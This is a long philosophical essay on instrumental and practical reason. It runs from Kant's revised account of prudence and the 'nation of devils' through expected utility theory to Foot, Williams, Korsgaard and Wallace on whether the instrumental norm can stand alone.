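A few years later, Kant said in a footnote that this account contained an error. In 1785 he had called rules of skill "problematic" imperatives, a term from logic for what is merely possible, because they serve merely possible ends. He now thought that this expression was contradictory and that he should have called them "technical". The footnote is in an introduction that he wrote for the *Critique of the Power of Judgement* but decided not to use. The introduction was not printed in full until 1838 (Bacin 2019, *The Error in the Groundwork*).

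Bacin finds the correction puzzling, since Kant doesn't explain the contradiction and had already used the word "technical" in the earlier book. Bacin reports a more favourable reading by Laura Papish, who suggests in *Kant's Revised Account of the Non-Moral Imperatives of Practical Reason* (2018) that "problematic" draws attention to the conditions under which an imperative applies to us, and "technical" to the craftsman's technique that human action generally needs. Bacin replies that this would explain a change of emphasis but not why Kant saw a contradiction. Perhaps Kant thought it odd to speak of a command that only possibly commands, though he doesn't say so.

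The change in his view of prudence is more important. In the unused introduction, Kant still gives prudence a separate place, because a prudent person has to work out what happiness consists in as well as how to get it. In the introduction he published, in *Kant's Critique of Judgement* (1790), he no longer mentions this difference. He divides practical rules into the technically practical, which rest on knowledge of nature, and the morally practical, which rest on the concept of freedom. He puts prudence with skill on the technical side, and describes it as skill in influencing people and their wills.

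Kant then says that all technically practical rules are mere corollaries of theoretical philosophy. Measuring a field, for example, applies geometry and doesn't require a second, practical geometry. He says that housekeeping, farming, statesmanship, the art of conversation and rules of diet are likewise not really parts of practical philosophy. Neither is the general doctrine of happiness, or even learning to control one's passions for the sake of happiness. These all consist of rules for producing an effect, and they depend on knowing what causes what.

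The foxglove handbook shows why this is plausible. "To stop a man's heart, give him this much" contains little information beyond "This much stops a man's heart". It adds the poisoner's wish to a medical fact. On this point Kant is very close to Hume, who thought reason guides action by discovering causes and effects.

But the reclassification seems to leave out the principle Kant defended in 1785, that anyone who wills an end must use the means to it. The man can learn from medicine what foxglove does, but not that he must follow this principle. Treating rules of skill as applied theory explains their content better than it explains why it is irrational to ignore them.

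Bacin argues that Kant's revision divides prudence into deciding what one's happiness consists in and finding the means to it. A person decides what his happiness consists in by adopting maxims, the general principles by which he shapes his own desires. In 1785 Kant had called the problem of happiness completely insoluble. On the later view, people solve it every day, each for himself, though nobody's solution is valid for everyone else. Finding the means is a skill that differs from others only because it deals with human beings and requires knowledge of how they behave in society.

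As a result, worldly prudence, which Kant had once subordinated to private prudence, becomes the main sense of the word. Bacin quotes a draft for the *Metaphysics of Morals* in which prudence is the skill of using other people as means to one's own purposes. In his *Anthropology*, Kant says that people usually become skilful by about twenty and prudent in their use of others by about forty.

Kant never announced this change, so Bacin infers it from what Kant says and omits in his later books. Lack of space could explain the omission in the 1790 introduction, but it is a less likely explanation for the *Metaphysics of Morals*, a book about practical philosophy, where Kant still says that all imperatives other than the categorical one are technical. A passage in his book on religion is harder to assess. It describes a rational self-love by which a person chooses both the ends that fit their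 lasting well-being and the best means to them. Bacin points out that Kant doesn't call this prudence, but it matches what he had called private prudence, so he may have dropped only the name.

### Nelson on prudence guided by morality

Nelson (2004), in *Moral and Political Prudence in Kant*, thinks readers have paid too much attention to this self-interested sort of prudence. He agrees that Kant usually means something like it, but he finds a second notion in Kant's writings on politics and education. This is a sense of what is appropriate in particular circumstances, and morality can guide it. Nelson believes this notion partly answers the common criticism that Kant has no place for Aristotle's practical wisdom.

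Much of his evidence comes from *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where Kant contrasts the "political moralist", who invents a morality to suit his own advantage as a statesman, with the "moral politician", who interprets the principles of political prudence so that they are consistent with morality. Kant says he can imagine a moral politician but not a political moralist, presumably because principles invented to suit a statesman's advantage would not be a morality.

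The moral politician has a duty to correct injustice in the constitution. But as Nelson explains, Kant allows him to leave an unjust arrangement in place until people are ready for a peaceful change, because even a bad legal order is better than none and premature reform could end in anarchy. A "despotic moralist", who applies the right principles immediately and everywhere, goes wrong through lack of prudence, since the principles of right determine the direction of reform but not its timing.

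Nelson also cites Kant's lectures on education, which describe training in skill, then in prudence and finally in morality. Training in prudence makes a child a citizen with public value. The child learns to direct society towards his own purposes, but also to adapt to it. This is more sociable than using other people as tools, although a confidence trickster also has to adapt to the people he exploits.

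Bacin objects that giving prudence two meanings overlooks how closely Kant connected its two tasks, settling what happiness is and finding the means to it. This doesn't quite answer Nelson's argument, because judging when a country is ready for reform is neither of those tasks.

A more serious difficulty is that the moral politician may not need a second kind of prudence. Suppose two ministers want to delay the same reform, one until it can succeed without bloodshed and the other until he has sold his estates. Both have to judge the mood of the army, the price of bread and how long the king is likely to live. The honest minister's judgement serves a better end and stays within moral limits, but the dishonest one could have given him excellent advice about timing. Nelson shows that Kant gave prudence an honourable role in politics, but not that Kant made goodness a condition of having it,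 as Aristotle did with practical wisdom.

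## Kant on clever beings without morality

The minister who delays a reform until he has sold his estates is prudent without being good, but he presumably knows that he is doing wrong. Kant seems to give different answers in different works about whether a being could be just as clever and have no idea of right and wrong.

Suppose a hotel cleaner finds an envelope of cash behind a bed after the guest has left. An honest cleaner hands it in because it belongs to the guest. A thief also knows whose money it is, but keeps it. A third cleaner, the calculator, can predict exactly what the guest, the manager and the police will do about missing money, but has never thought of the guest as having a claim to it. In Kant's terms, the honest cleaner has moral reason and obeys it, the thief has it and disobeys it, and the calculator lacks it.

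### The cool scoundrel

At the start of the *Groundwork*, Kant says that a villain's coolness makes him worse. He is correcting the ancient philosophers, who praised moderation, self-control and sober reflection without qualification. Suppose an old man surprises two burglars on his stairs. One panics and runs. The other thinks for a moment, cuts the telephone wire and goes back to filling his bag. The second burglar's composure makes him more dangerous. Kant adds that coolness makes a villain "immediately" more abominable to us, which seems to mean apart from any extra harm he does.

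Kant doesn't explain this reaction. A likely explanation is that panic partly excuses a man, whereas the cool burglar had time to consider what he was doing and did it anyway. This assumes that he could have acted on a better motive. A crocodile can't, so we don't find it abominable for keeping still before it strikes.

The example therefore supports the possibility claim, but it doesn't show that there could be a calculator. Kant seems to rule one out in the preface to the same book, where he says that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, not only humans.

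Kant, in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793), explains how someone can know the moral law and still disobey it. He thinks everyone always has both respect for the law and self-love, but good and bad people differ in which one they make a condition of the other. The honest cleaner looks after her own happiness as long as that requires nothing wrong, while the thief does what is right as long as it doesn't mean sacrificing too much. Kant says that even the most wicked person does not reject the law "in the manner of a rebel". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* also explains that the propensity to evil is compatible with accepting morality's requirements, so far as they fit one's inclinations.

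The two cleaners might behave identically for years. Kant's example is a person who tells the truth to avoid the worry of keeping lies consistent. He considers such a person bad at root, however good the conduct looks. He distinguishes this badness from frailty, in which people adopt the right principle but are too weak to follow it, and from impurity, in which they do their duty but need an additional motive to do it.

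Kant thinks the Stoics missed this kind of badness. He says they set wisdom against folly, as if people went wrong only by carelessly letting their inclinations deceive them. In his view, the inclinations are innocent, and the real enemy is a bad principle that "hides behind reason". He calls the reason that brings a person's inclinations into harmony "prudence", and reserves the name "wisdom" for the reason that opposes what is contrary to the moral law. So "wisdom", unlike "skill" and "prudence", remains a term of moral praise for Kant.

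### The political moralist

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant contrasts the moral politician with the political moralist, who invents a morality to suit a statesman's advantage. He introduces them with the biblical instruction to be clever as snakes and guileless as doves. The moral politician lets the demand to be guileless limit his cleverness. The political moralist makes the same reversal as the thief by starting with his goal and then looking for principles that will permit it.

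Kant lists three maxims that such people secretly follow. The first is to act first and justify later, since elegant reasons for seizing a province are easier to find once the fighting is over. The second is to deny responsibility, for example by blaming a rebellion on the obstinacy of the people one has driven to despair. The third is to divide and conquer. Machiavelli's prince could have used all three. Kant says these maxims no longer fool anybody, and great powers are ashamed of them only when the maxims fail.

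One of Kant's objections is that political prudence is too uncertain to rely on. Nobody knows whether discipline or appeals to vanity will keep a people obedient and prosperous for longer, and nearly every form of government has failed at some point in history. He thinks duty is much clearer. A political moralist could reply that statesmen have to guess, and that an informed guess is better than none. Kant also claims that the less people let their conduct depend on the end they seek, the more they promote it. He offers little evidence for this, and he admits that experience often refutes the saying that honesty is the best policy.

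Kant's test of publicity is more useful. He says that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could not succeed once its principle became public. A large state that wanted to absorb a small neighbour lying between two parts of its territory could not announce this principle, because other small states would unite against it. The woman with the fake investment fund could not say in her brochure that she pays early savers out of later deposits. Kant points out that passing the test does not prove a policy just, because somebody powerful enough has no need to hide an unjust plan.

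A purely calculating being could apply Kant's publicity test as accurately as an honest minister, and would use it to find out which plans to keep secret. Kant thinks the political moralist also has some respect for the idea of right. His evidence is that people give the idea of public law all due honour even while they invent pretences to escape it in practice. This is weak evidence, because a ruler with no respect for right would invent the same pretences if other people cared about right.

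Kant also objects to the political moralist's excuse for injustice, that people are by nature incapable of doing better. If everything people do were a mere mechanism of nature, he says, the concept of right would be an empty thought, and practical wisdom would be only the art of using that mechanism to govern them. To answer the political moralist fully, Kant needs to show that people are free.

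### Why a free will is under the moral law

In the last part of the *Groundwork*, Kant argues that "a free will and a will under moral laws are one and the same". He treats the will as a kind of cause. It is free in a negative sense if nothing outside it determines what it does, and he counts a person's own inclinations as outside. But every cause must follow some law, so a free will must follow one too. That law cannot come from outside the will, so the will must give it to itself. Kant thinks it can only be the moral law, because any rule for getting a particular thing would depend on wanting that thing.

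Being "under" the law here means being bound by it, as a thief is even when she breaks it. If "under" meant "obeying", nobody could steal freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* contrasts this view, in which the rational will is the author of the law that binds it, with Hume's.

The last step of the argument is open to doubt. A person might freely adopt the rule of always doing whatever brings her the most comfort. Kant could reply that her desire for comfort then determines her will. But in the *Religion* he says that an incentive can move a free will only if the person has taken it up into her maxim, the principle she acts on. On that account, she is free and has a rule, so Kant needs a further reason why she is also bound by a different rule that she didn't adopt.

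In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant starts from people's awareness of the moral law and argues that it reveals their freedom. He imagines a man who says that he cannot resist his lust when the opportunity arises. The man would obviously resist it if he were going to be hanged immediately afterwards on a gallows in front of the house. Kant then imagines that the man's prince threatens to hang him on the same gallows unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person whom the prince wants to destroy. The man may not dare to say that he *would* refuse, but he has to admit that he could. Kant concludes that the man knows he can refuse because he knows he ought to, and that without the moral law he would never have discovered that he was free.

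The calculator would deal easily with the first half of the story, which only requires comparing an evening's pleasure with death. In the second half it would give the false evidence, because it would understand that refusing leads to the gallows and would see no reason to consider refusing. The story illustrates well what the calculator lacks, but it is less convincing as a proof of freedom, since a man can be certain that he could do something and be wrong. Kant calls our consciousness of the moral law a "fact of reason" and thinks it gives us practical grounds for believing that we are free, but he does not claim to have proved freedom as one proves a theorem or a fact about nature.

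The word "our" raises a difficulty about other kinds of rational being. Gomes and Stephenson ask in *On the Practical Necessity of the Categories* (2026) whether all finite thinkers must share our most basic concepts, such as cause. Their answer depends partly on whether we can know that all such thinkers are under the moral law, or only that human beings are.

Gomes and Stephenson find some support for the narrower view. Kant says we cannot tell whether other thinking beings perceive things in space and time, as we do. If the moral law also comes to us simply as a fact, perhaps we can't tell whether it comes to them either. When he introduces the fact of reason, he says that pure reason gives a law "(to the human being)". But earlier in the same book, another parenthesis extends his claim from the human will to the will of all rational beings. In the *Groundwork* he says that we must prove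 freedom for all beings that are rational and have a will, and that experience of human nature is not enough to do this. Gomes and Stephenson think the narrower view still needs further argument.

Even the wider claim may not cover the calculator, because Kant applies it to rational beings that have a *will*. He could still allow for a being that reasons brilliantly but has no will in his sense.

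### The footnote in the *Religion*

Kant considers roughly this possibility in a footnote to the *Religion*. The main text describes three predispositions in human nature. Animality covers the drives to survive, reproduce and live in company, and needs no reason. Humanity is a form of self-love in which people judge their own happiness by comparing themselves with others, which requires reason. Personality is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient motive by itself, and it makes a being accountable.

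In the footnote, Kant says that personality does not follow automatically from having enough reason, at least so far as we can see. A being might have a great deal of reason and still need incentives from objects of desire to move it. It could use all its reason to work out which incentives add up to the most and how to satisfy them, and never suspect that there was such a thing as a moral law. Kant adds that if the law were not given within us, no amount of clever reasoning would have produced it. On this account, making the calculator more intelligent would improve its forecasts about the police but would not lead it to think that the money belongs to the guest.

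Some commentators have called this Kant's worst mistake. Allen Wood argued that the footnote is inconsistent with the rest of Kant's ethics. Wood points out that elsewhere Kant uses "humanity" to mean the power to set ends and organise them. A being that does this has to judge some ends better than others, so it needs a standard of value. If Kant is right that morality is the foundation of all such standards, any being with humanity could recognise the moral law and respond to it, and so would have personality too.

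The step about standards is the weakest. The calculator could rank a hot bath above a newspaper by how much it expected to enjoy each, and the being in Kant's footnote seems to rank things in much the same way. Wood could answer that the calculator is only measuring its desires, not judging anything to be worth having. But then the being in the footnote may not set ends in Wood's sense, in which case the inconsistency disappears.

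Samuel Kahn (2013), who is not the Machiavelli scholar, defends Kant along these lines in *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of 'Humanity'*. (The title cites the footnote by its place in the standard German edition.) He argues that Kant uses "humanity" in different senses. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* it means the power to set ends. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* Kant uses it interchangeably with "personality", but it can't have that sense in the footnote, which separates the two. In the *Religion* he says that humanity rests on practical reason, but on reason "subservient to other incentives". Kahn takes this to mean merely instrumental reason, which finds means to whatever the being's desires supply. A being with only this kind of reason would not be free even in the negative sense, so Kant's argument that a free will is under the moral law would not apply to it.

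A passage a few pages later in the *Religion* supports Kahn. Kant says there that a freely acting being exempt from the moral law is a self-contradiction, like a cause that operates without any laws. The two passages are consistent only if the being in the footnote isn't free.

Kahn's phrase "merely instrumental" is slightly too narrow. The being in the footnote also decides *which* incentives to satisfy, and in the *Groundwork* Kant treated combining all of one's aims as more than skill in reaching any one of them. Humanity in the *Religion* also supplies ends of its own. Kant says that it produces the wish for standing in other people's eyes, and that jealousy and rivalry can grow from this wish. Kahn could reply that weighing desires doesn't amount to choosing between them if the weightiest set is bound to win, which is roughly how Hobbes described deliberation. The reply seems right about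 freedom, and the charge of inconsistency depends on that point.

Kahn also suggests that you and I may be such beings. The honest cleaner can't rationally believe that she is unable to set her own ends, but it is still logically possible that a mechanism produced her apparent choice. He reads the footnote as a warning not to confuse what we must believe with what must be so. This reading agrees with Kant's general modesty about freedom, but it fits the end of the footnote less well. There Kant treats the moral law as something we do find within ourselves, and contrasts us with the being that never suspects it.

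In the footnote, Kant claims only that, so far as we can see, moral reason does not follow from reason. This leaves open whether a being could really have reason without moral reason. Nobody can work out from the idea of water alone that it contains hydrogen, but there is no water without hydrogen. Some connection that we cannot see might likewise prevent the calculator from existing. But Kant gives up any claim to know from the mere idea of a rational being that the calculator is impossible.

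### A nation of devils

Two years later, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant applied a similar thought to politics. He argued that even a race of devils could have a state, as long as they had understanding. He was answering the common claim that a republic would need a nation of angels because selfish human beings could never sustain one. Each devil wants general laws for his own protection but is secretly inclined to exempt himself. The problem is to design a constitution under which their hostile intentions check one another, so that in public they behave as if they had none and can be made good citizens even if they are not morally good.

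Suppose a devil who bakes bread wants to sell underweight loaves. A rival baker would report him to take his customers. The inspector would gladly accept a bribe, but his deputy wants his job and is watching for one. The loaves are therefore the right weight, even though nobody in the town cares about honest weight.

The deputy might prefer a share of the bribe. Any devil who was sure of escaping detection would break the law, so the state would have to catch nearly everyone or punish very harshly, as Hobbes's sovereign would. Kant says the problem must be soluble but does not work out a constitution that would solve it. He needs only the claim that a constitution can work without first making people morally better, and existing states give this some support. He does not make the stronger claim, as Hobbes did against the Foole, that each devil would always gain by keeping the rules.

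The devils in Kant's political essay want to survive, so laws can manage them. Kant uses the idea differently in the *Religion*, where a devilish being would take opposition to the moral law as its motive. A devilish being of this kind might wreck the state even if it died as a result, so no system of penalties could control it. Kant denies that any human being is like that.

It is less clear whether the devils are evil. If they have only understanding, they can only calculate. Kant says in his footnote that only the moral law within us makes us aware that we are accountable for our actions. A devil without it could be dangerous, but he would no more deserve blame than a river that floods a village, so it would be odd to call him a devil at all. The state could restrain him and deter him with threats, but it could not justly call him guilty.

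If the devils know the moral law and always put self-love first, they can be guilty in the same way as the thieving cleaner, though they are more consistent. Kant's wording allows this reading, because he says only what the devils would need for the problem to have a solution, and they may have more than that. His remark that each devil secretly makes an exception of himself may also suggest that they recognise the law as binding. But Hobbes's Foole makes exceptions to rules that he regards as merely useful, so the remark doesn't settle the matter.

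The constitution works the same whether or not citizens have a sense of moral duty. The baker sells full loaves because he fears his rival, and he would do so even if he had never thought that he owed his customers the right weight.

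## Instrumental reason in the twentieth century

Kant ranked the commands of morality above the counsels of prudence. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for a proof of a similar ranking but couldn't find one. It seemed self-evident to him both that a person should care about his own good as a whole and that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. Usually the same conduct serves both principles. But a soldier who could save his company by dying has reason both to sacrifice himself and to stay safe, and Sidgwick knew of no third principle to decide between them. He concluded that unless a God compensates the soldier after death, practical reason is divided against itself.

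The conflict disappears if reason never sets ends. In the preface to *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, Bertrand Russell (1954) wrote that "reason" has a perfectly clear meaning: it is the choice of the right means to an end one wishes to achieve, and it "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". He also endorsed Hume's sentence about reason being the slave of the passions there, and said that only desires, emotions and passions can cause actions. He thus accepted both the scope claim and the motivation claim, and used "reason" in the neutral sense that the naming claim requires.

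Russell presented this as the meaning of the word "reason", but that settles less than he thought. Clarke could have accepted the definition and used another name for the faculty that perceives what is fitting. Russell also thought ethics was more than opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined good effects in the same book as those that lead to approval, and the right act as the one that, on the available evidence, is likely to have the best effects. A person could therefore discover what she ought to do, as she might discover a scientific fact, and still not want to do it.

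### Expected utility

Most means only make an end more likely, so a theory of choosing means has to deal with chance. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, supplied one in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They considered choices between lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the version that textbooks now use, a person's preferences have to meet four conditions:

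- Given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and some third thing to a gamble between B and that same thing at the same odds.

If her preferences meet these conditions, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher *expected* utility. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The numbers only record what she prefers. They need not measure pleasure or selfish advantage, and someone who wants nothing except the prosperity of strangers can have a utility function too.

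Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are with dice. The statistician Leonard Savage dropped this assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started with preferences among acts whose results depend on unknown facts, and showed that sufficiently consistent preferences determine a set of probabilities as well as a utility function. For example, if a woman would rather have a chance to win ten pounds if a particular horse wins than if a fair coin lands heads, she treats the horse's chance of winning as better than a half.

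The axioms do not restrict what a person may want. Suppose Kant's physician and poisoner are treating the same patient, whose heart is failing, and both use a foxglove handbook that lists the chances in the table below. The physician assigns a utility of 100 to recovery and 0 to death. She is indifferent between staying ill for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of recovery and a 40 per cent chance of death, so she assigns 60 to continued illness. The poisoner's preferences are the reverse of hers throughout, so his utilities are −100 for recovery, −60 for continued illness and 0 for death.

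| Choice | Recovers | Stays ill | Dies | Physician's expected utility | Poisoner's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dose | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 82.8 | −82.8 |
| No dose | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 54 | −54 |
| Large dose | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 16 | −16 |

The physician calculates the value of the small dose as 0.60 × 100 + 0.38 × 60 + 0.02 × 0 = 82.8. This is her highest figure, so she gives the small dose. The poisoner does the same sums with the signs changed. His highest figure is −16, for the large dose, so he gives that. Either of them would give nothing if the preferred bottle were missing, and both would benefit from a more accurate handbook.

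Reversing any consistent set of preferences produces another consistent set. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, and therefore A to C, then a person with the opposite preferences ranks C over B over A. The other three axioms also still hold after the reversal, so no argument from these axioms alone could favour the physician.

The example makes the possibility claim precise, since the same knowledge and the same procedure serve opposite ends equally well. It doesn't establish the scope claim. A valid argument can have false premises, because logicians assess validity and leave the truth of the premises to others. Decision theorists leave the goodness of ends to others in the same way, which no more shows that ends can't be bad than logic shows that premises can't be false.

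The axioms also do more than help people find means, as Savage learned when the French economist Maurice Allais tested him with two choices. The first was between half a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of two and a half million, an 89 per cent chance of half a million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Savage preferred the certain half million. The second was between an 11 per cent chance of half a million and a 10 per cent chance of two and a half million, and he preferred the chance at the larger prize.

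Savage then imagined drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets. Whichever option he took, tickets 12 to 100 would pay half a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Only tickets 1 to 11 could make a difference, and in both choices he could have either half a million on all eleven or two and a half million on ten of them and nothing on the other. He decided that his second preference had been a mistake and changed it, although he had learned nothing new about how to get money. For such reasons, Jean Hampton argued in the 1990s that expected utility theory is not purely instrumental, because it sets standards for how a person's preferences fit together as well as for her choice of means.

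The economist Herbert Simon doubted that anyone could live by this theory. Real people don't have a complete ranking of outcomes or a list of all their options, so they search until they find something good enough. But he kept the instrumental conception. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he wrote that reason is wholly instrumental and cannot tell us where to go, only how to get there. He called it "a gun for hire" that can serve any goals we have, good or bad. He argued that reasoning needs premises, and that no conclusion about what we ought to do follows unless at least one premise contains an "ought". That is true, but it leaves open how people come by their first premises. Aquinas could have accepted this argument and said that natural reason supplies them.

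Max Horkheimer, a German philosopher who left for America after the Nazis came to power, had already attacked this conception in *Eclipse of Reason* (1947). He called it "subjective reason" and contrasted it with the "objective reason" of Plato and Aristotle, who thought people could reason about which ends are worth having. Once people think of reason as mere calculation, he argued, they can no longer say that cruelty or oppression is unreasonable in itself, only that it suits some purposes and not others. He feared this would leave them with no rational defence against a dictator.

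Horkheimer described what we would lose by giving up objective reason, but that doesn't show that we have it. Russell felt the loss himself, writing in 1960 that he couldn't refute the arguments for the subjectivity of values, but also couldn't believe that "all that is wrong with wanton cruelty is that I don't like it".

### Foot and Williams on people who don't care about morality

Many philosophers who rejected Kant's proofs still agreed with him that moral requirements are categorical. The British philosopher Philippa Foot denied this in her 1972 paper *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*. *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative*, from a year earlier, contains much of the argument. In it, Foot imagines a club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room, then learns that the man is resigning the next day and would be delighted to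 cause a scandal. The secretary doesn't have to take back what he said, because the rule applies to all members whatever they want. But nobody thinks the rule by itself gives this man a reason to obey.

The moral "should" also applies to people whatever they want. A thief who doesn't care about property is still dishonest. Kant's followers infer that the thief has a reason not to steal, and Foot answers with a dilemma. If a "should" of this kind always gives reasons, then anyone can create reasons by making up silly rules. If it doesn't, Kant's followers have to explain why the moral "should" does. Foot thought nobody had explained this. She says in the 1972 paper that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, 2018).

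Kant feared that without categorical imperatives, people would behave well only when it benefited them. Foot attributes this fear to his belief that all action from desire aims at the agent's own pleasure. She points out that people often want others' happiness for its own sake, so charity doesn't need a categorical imperative. Honesty is harder for her to explain this way because it isn't defined by any end. She suggests that honest people care about the common good and want to live openly with their neighbours, so they reject deceit even when they could hide it.

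Kant objected to treating people in the army of duty as if they were volunteers, but Foot says she sees them exactly that way. She observes that the people of Leningrad held out through years of siege without worrying that their loyalty to the city was only something they happened to feel.

Foot's smoking-room example shows that we can't infer from the grammar of "should" that someone has a reason to act. It doesn't show that morality is no better supported than etiquette, and Foot didn't claim that it does. If Kant could prove that acting wrongly is irrational, she says, everyone would have a reason to act morally. She argues only that people who reject his proof have no other ground for believing in categorical imperatives.

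Foot also made an often overlooked exception. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she still held that everyone has reason to pursue their own interests, whatever they desire. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, argues that this claim needs as much defence as morality does, because the rule that we should take the means to our ends does not require us to prefer our overall happiness to one strong desire. Economists sometimes reply that happiness isn't a separate end, only the greatest possible satisfaction of the ends we already have. Korsgaard answers that maximising our own satisfaction may require sacrificing one of our desires, just as maximising total happiness may require sacrificing one person, and that this sacrifice needs to be justified.

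Defenders of self-interest may say that nobody really wants what will make them unhappy. If a man pours himself vinegar, thinking it is vodka, we can correctly tell him that he doesn't want to drink it. Korsgaard thinks it absurd to tell an addict that he doesn't want his heroin. If we are tempted to say so, it is because we think he ought not to want it, which is a judgement about ends.

Bernard Williams arrived at a position near Foot's by asking what it is to have a reason. In *Internal and External Reasons*, first published in 1980, he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motives he already has. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, because correcting his belief would remove his desire to drink it. If a man is cruel to his wife and nothing he cares about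 would lead him to stop, then on Williams's view he has no reason to treat her better, though we can still call him brutal and selfish.

Readers often took this to support Hume against Kant. *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* (Kong 2012) says that many philosophers thought the Humean picture of instrumental reason fitted Williams's requirement best. But Williams himself allowed deliberation to include much more than finding means, such as working out how to fit several aims into one week, deciding which aims matter most, and using imagination, which can create new desires. It is hard to say in advance where deliberation this broad must stop. Korsgaard's answer to doubts about motivation applies here too. If some course of reasoning could bring every rational person to accept morality, the cruel husband would have a reason to stop that satisfies Williams's test.

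### Whether the instrumental norm can stand alone

Russell and Simon took for granted that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, and doubted only whether it requires anything else. In the 1990s several philosophers asked where even this requirement comes from.

Hume is an awkward source for instrumentalism. Elijah Millgram, in *Was Hume a Humean?*, and Hampton, in *Does Hume Have an Instrumental Conception of Practical Reason?*, both published in 1995, argued that he had no instrumental norm. Hume attributes every fault in choosing means to a false judgement. A smoker who wants above all to live, knows that he must stop smoking, and lights up anyway has therefore broken no rule of reason, though an instrumentalist has to say that he has. On this reading, Hume was a sceptic about all practical reason, and his modern followers accept a norm that his theory doesn't support.

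In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard turned this into an argument that nobody can be *only* an instrumentalist. Suppose a man wants to save a bad tooth and knows that only a dentist can do it, but he is lying on the sofa at the time of his three o'clock appointment.

The argument starts from the idea that a rule can guide people only if they can knowingly break it. The man with the vinegar hasn't broken any rule of reason, because his action made sense given what he believed. A rule of reason also can't just describe how people predictably behave. In her lecture on egoism, Korsgaard remarks that even if everyone predictably cried and stamped their feet when criticised, reason wouldn't require them to.

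If the man's end is whatever he actually pursues, then at three o'clock his end is to lie on the sofa, and he has taken the means to it. The result is the same if his end is whatever he wants most and people always do what they want most. Either way, he takes the means to his end however he spends the afternoon, so he can't break the rule and it doesn't guide him.

So we can say that he has gone wrong only if saving the tooth is still his end while he lies there. Neither his behaviour nor the strength of his desire makes it his end. According to Korsgaard, he must regard it as something he has reason to hold to even when he would rather do something else. That requires a norm about which ends to hold to, which the instrumental rule can't supply because it applies only once the end is fixed.

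*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, which defends the opposing view, quotes Korsgaard's conclusion that hypothetical imperatives cannot exist without categorical ones, "or anyway without something which gives normative status to our ends". The second claim is much weaker than the first. A rule such as "Stick to what you have decided unless you find a reason to change your mind" would give normative status to the man's end, and the poisoner could follow it faithfully. To reach morality, Korsgaard needs her further argument that people who treat their own decisions as reasons are making laws for themselves, and that such laws must be universal. The case of the man on the sofa supports the weaker claim much better than the stronger one.

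*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* rejects even the modest one. Its example is someone who is determined to lose twenty pounds and believes that the only way is to give up chocolate. She can't consistently remain determined to lose the weight and refuse to give up chocolate. Because she still longs for chocolate, she experiences this necessity as a demand, and on this account an instrumental "ought" is nothing more than that. The demand comes from her own will and disappears if she abandons the diet. She doesn't need to think the diet is good. People sometimes adopt an end knowing they ought not to, and they are still bound to take the means as long as they keep that end.

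This is a natural description of dieting, but Korsgaard would ask what happens when the woman eats a bar. The paper allows that she may be making an exception while keeping her end. It must then explain how this differs from dropping the end for the afternoon, and it says only that she is still determined.

In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, R. Jay Wallace (2001) tries to say what such determination involves. He agrees with Korsgaard that intending something is more than desiring it, since it means committing oneself to bringing it about, but he denies that one must also approve of it. His evidence is what he calls cleverness, a word he takes loosely from Aristotle and uses for skill in pursuing ends that the agent herself thinks bad. A woman decides at midnight, against her better judgement, to get a bottle of rum, and tracks down the only shop in town that will sell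 her one. She is reasoning well about means. If she had kept her intention but made no attempt to find a shop, she would have been irrational in a further way.

It doesn't follow that she *ought* to go to the shop. Wallace thinks the rule concerns the combination of her attitudes. If she intends to get the rum and believes that she must go to the shop to get it, she can satisfy the rule by going or by giving up the rum. He compares this with logic, where someone who believes that it is Sunday, and that the bank is shut on Sundays, need not conclude that the bank is shut and may do better to check what day it is.

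Wallace then explains why the bad combination is irrational. To intend to get the rum, the woman must at least believe that she can get it. She also believes that she can get it only if she intends to go to the shop, and she knows that she doesn't intend to go. These three beliefs are inconsistent, so the instrumental rule draws its force from the ordinary requirement to have coherent beliefs. The argument is most convincing when the shop is about to close, because earlier in the evening she could consistently believe that she will make up her mind later.

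Wallace considers another objection, that a woman who wrongly believed she had decided to go would have coherent beliefs and still be failing to take the means. He replies that people can hardly be wrong about their own intentions for long. Even so, it seems odd to locate the fault in a person's beliefs. The problem with the man on the sofa seems to be that he isn't getting up, and making his beliefs about whether he will get up coherent doesn't seem to be the remedy.

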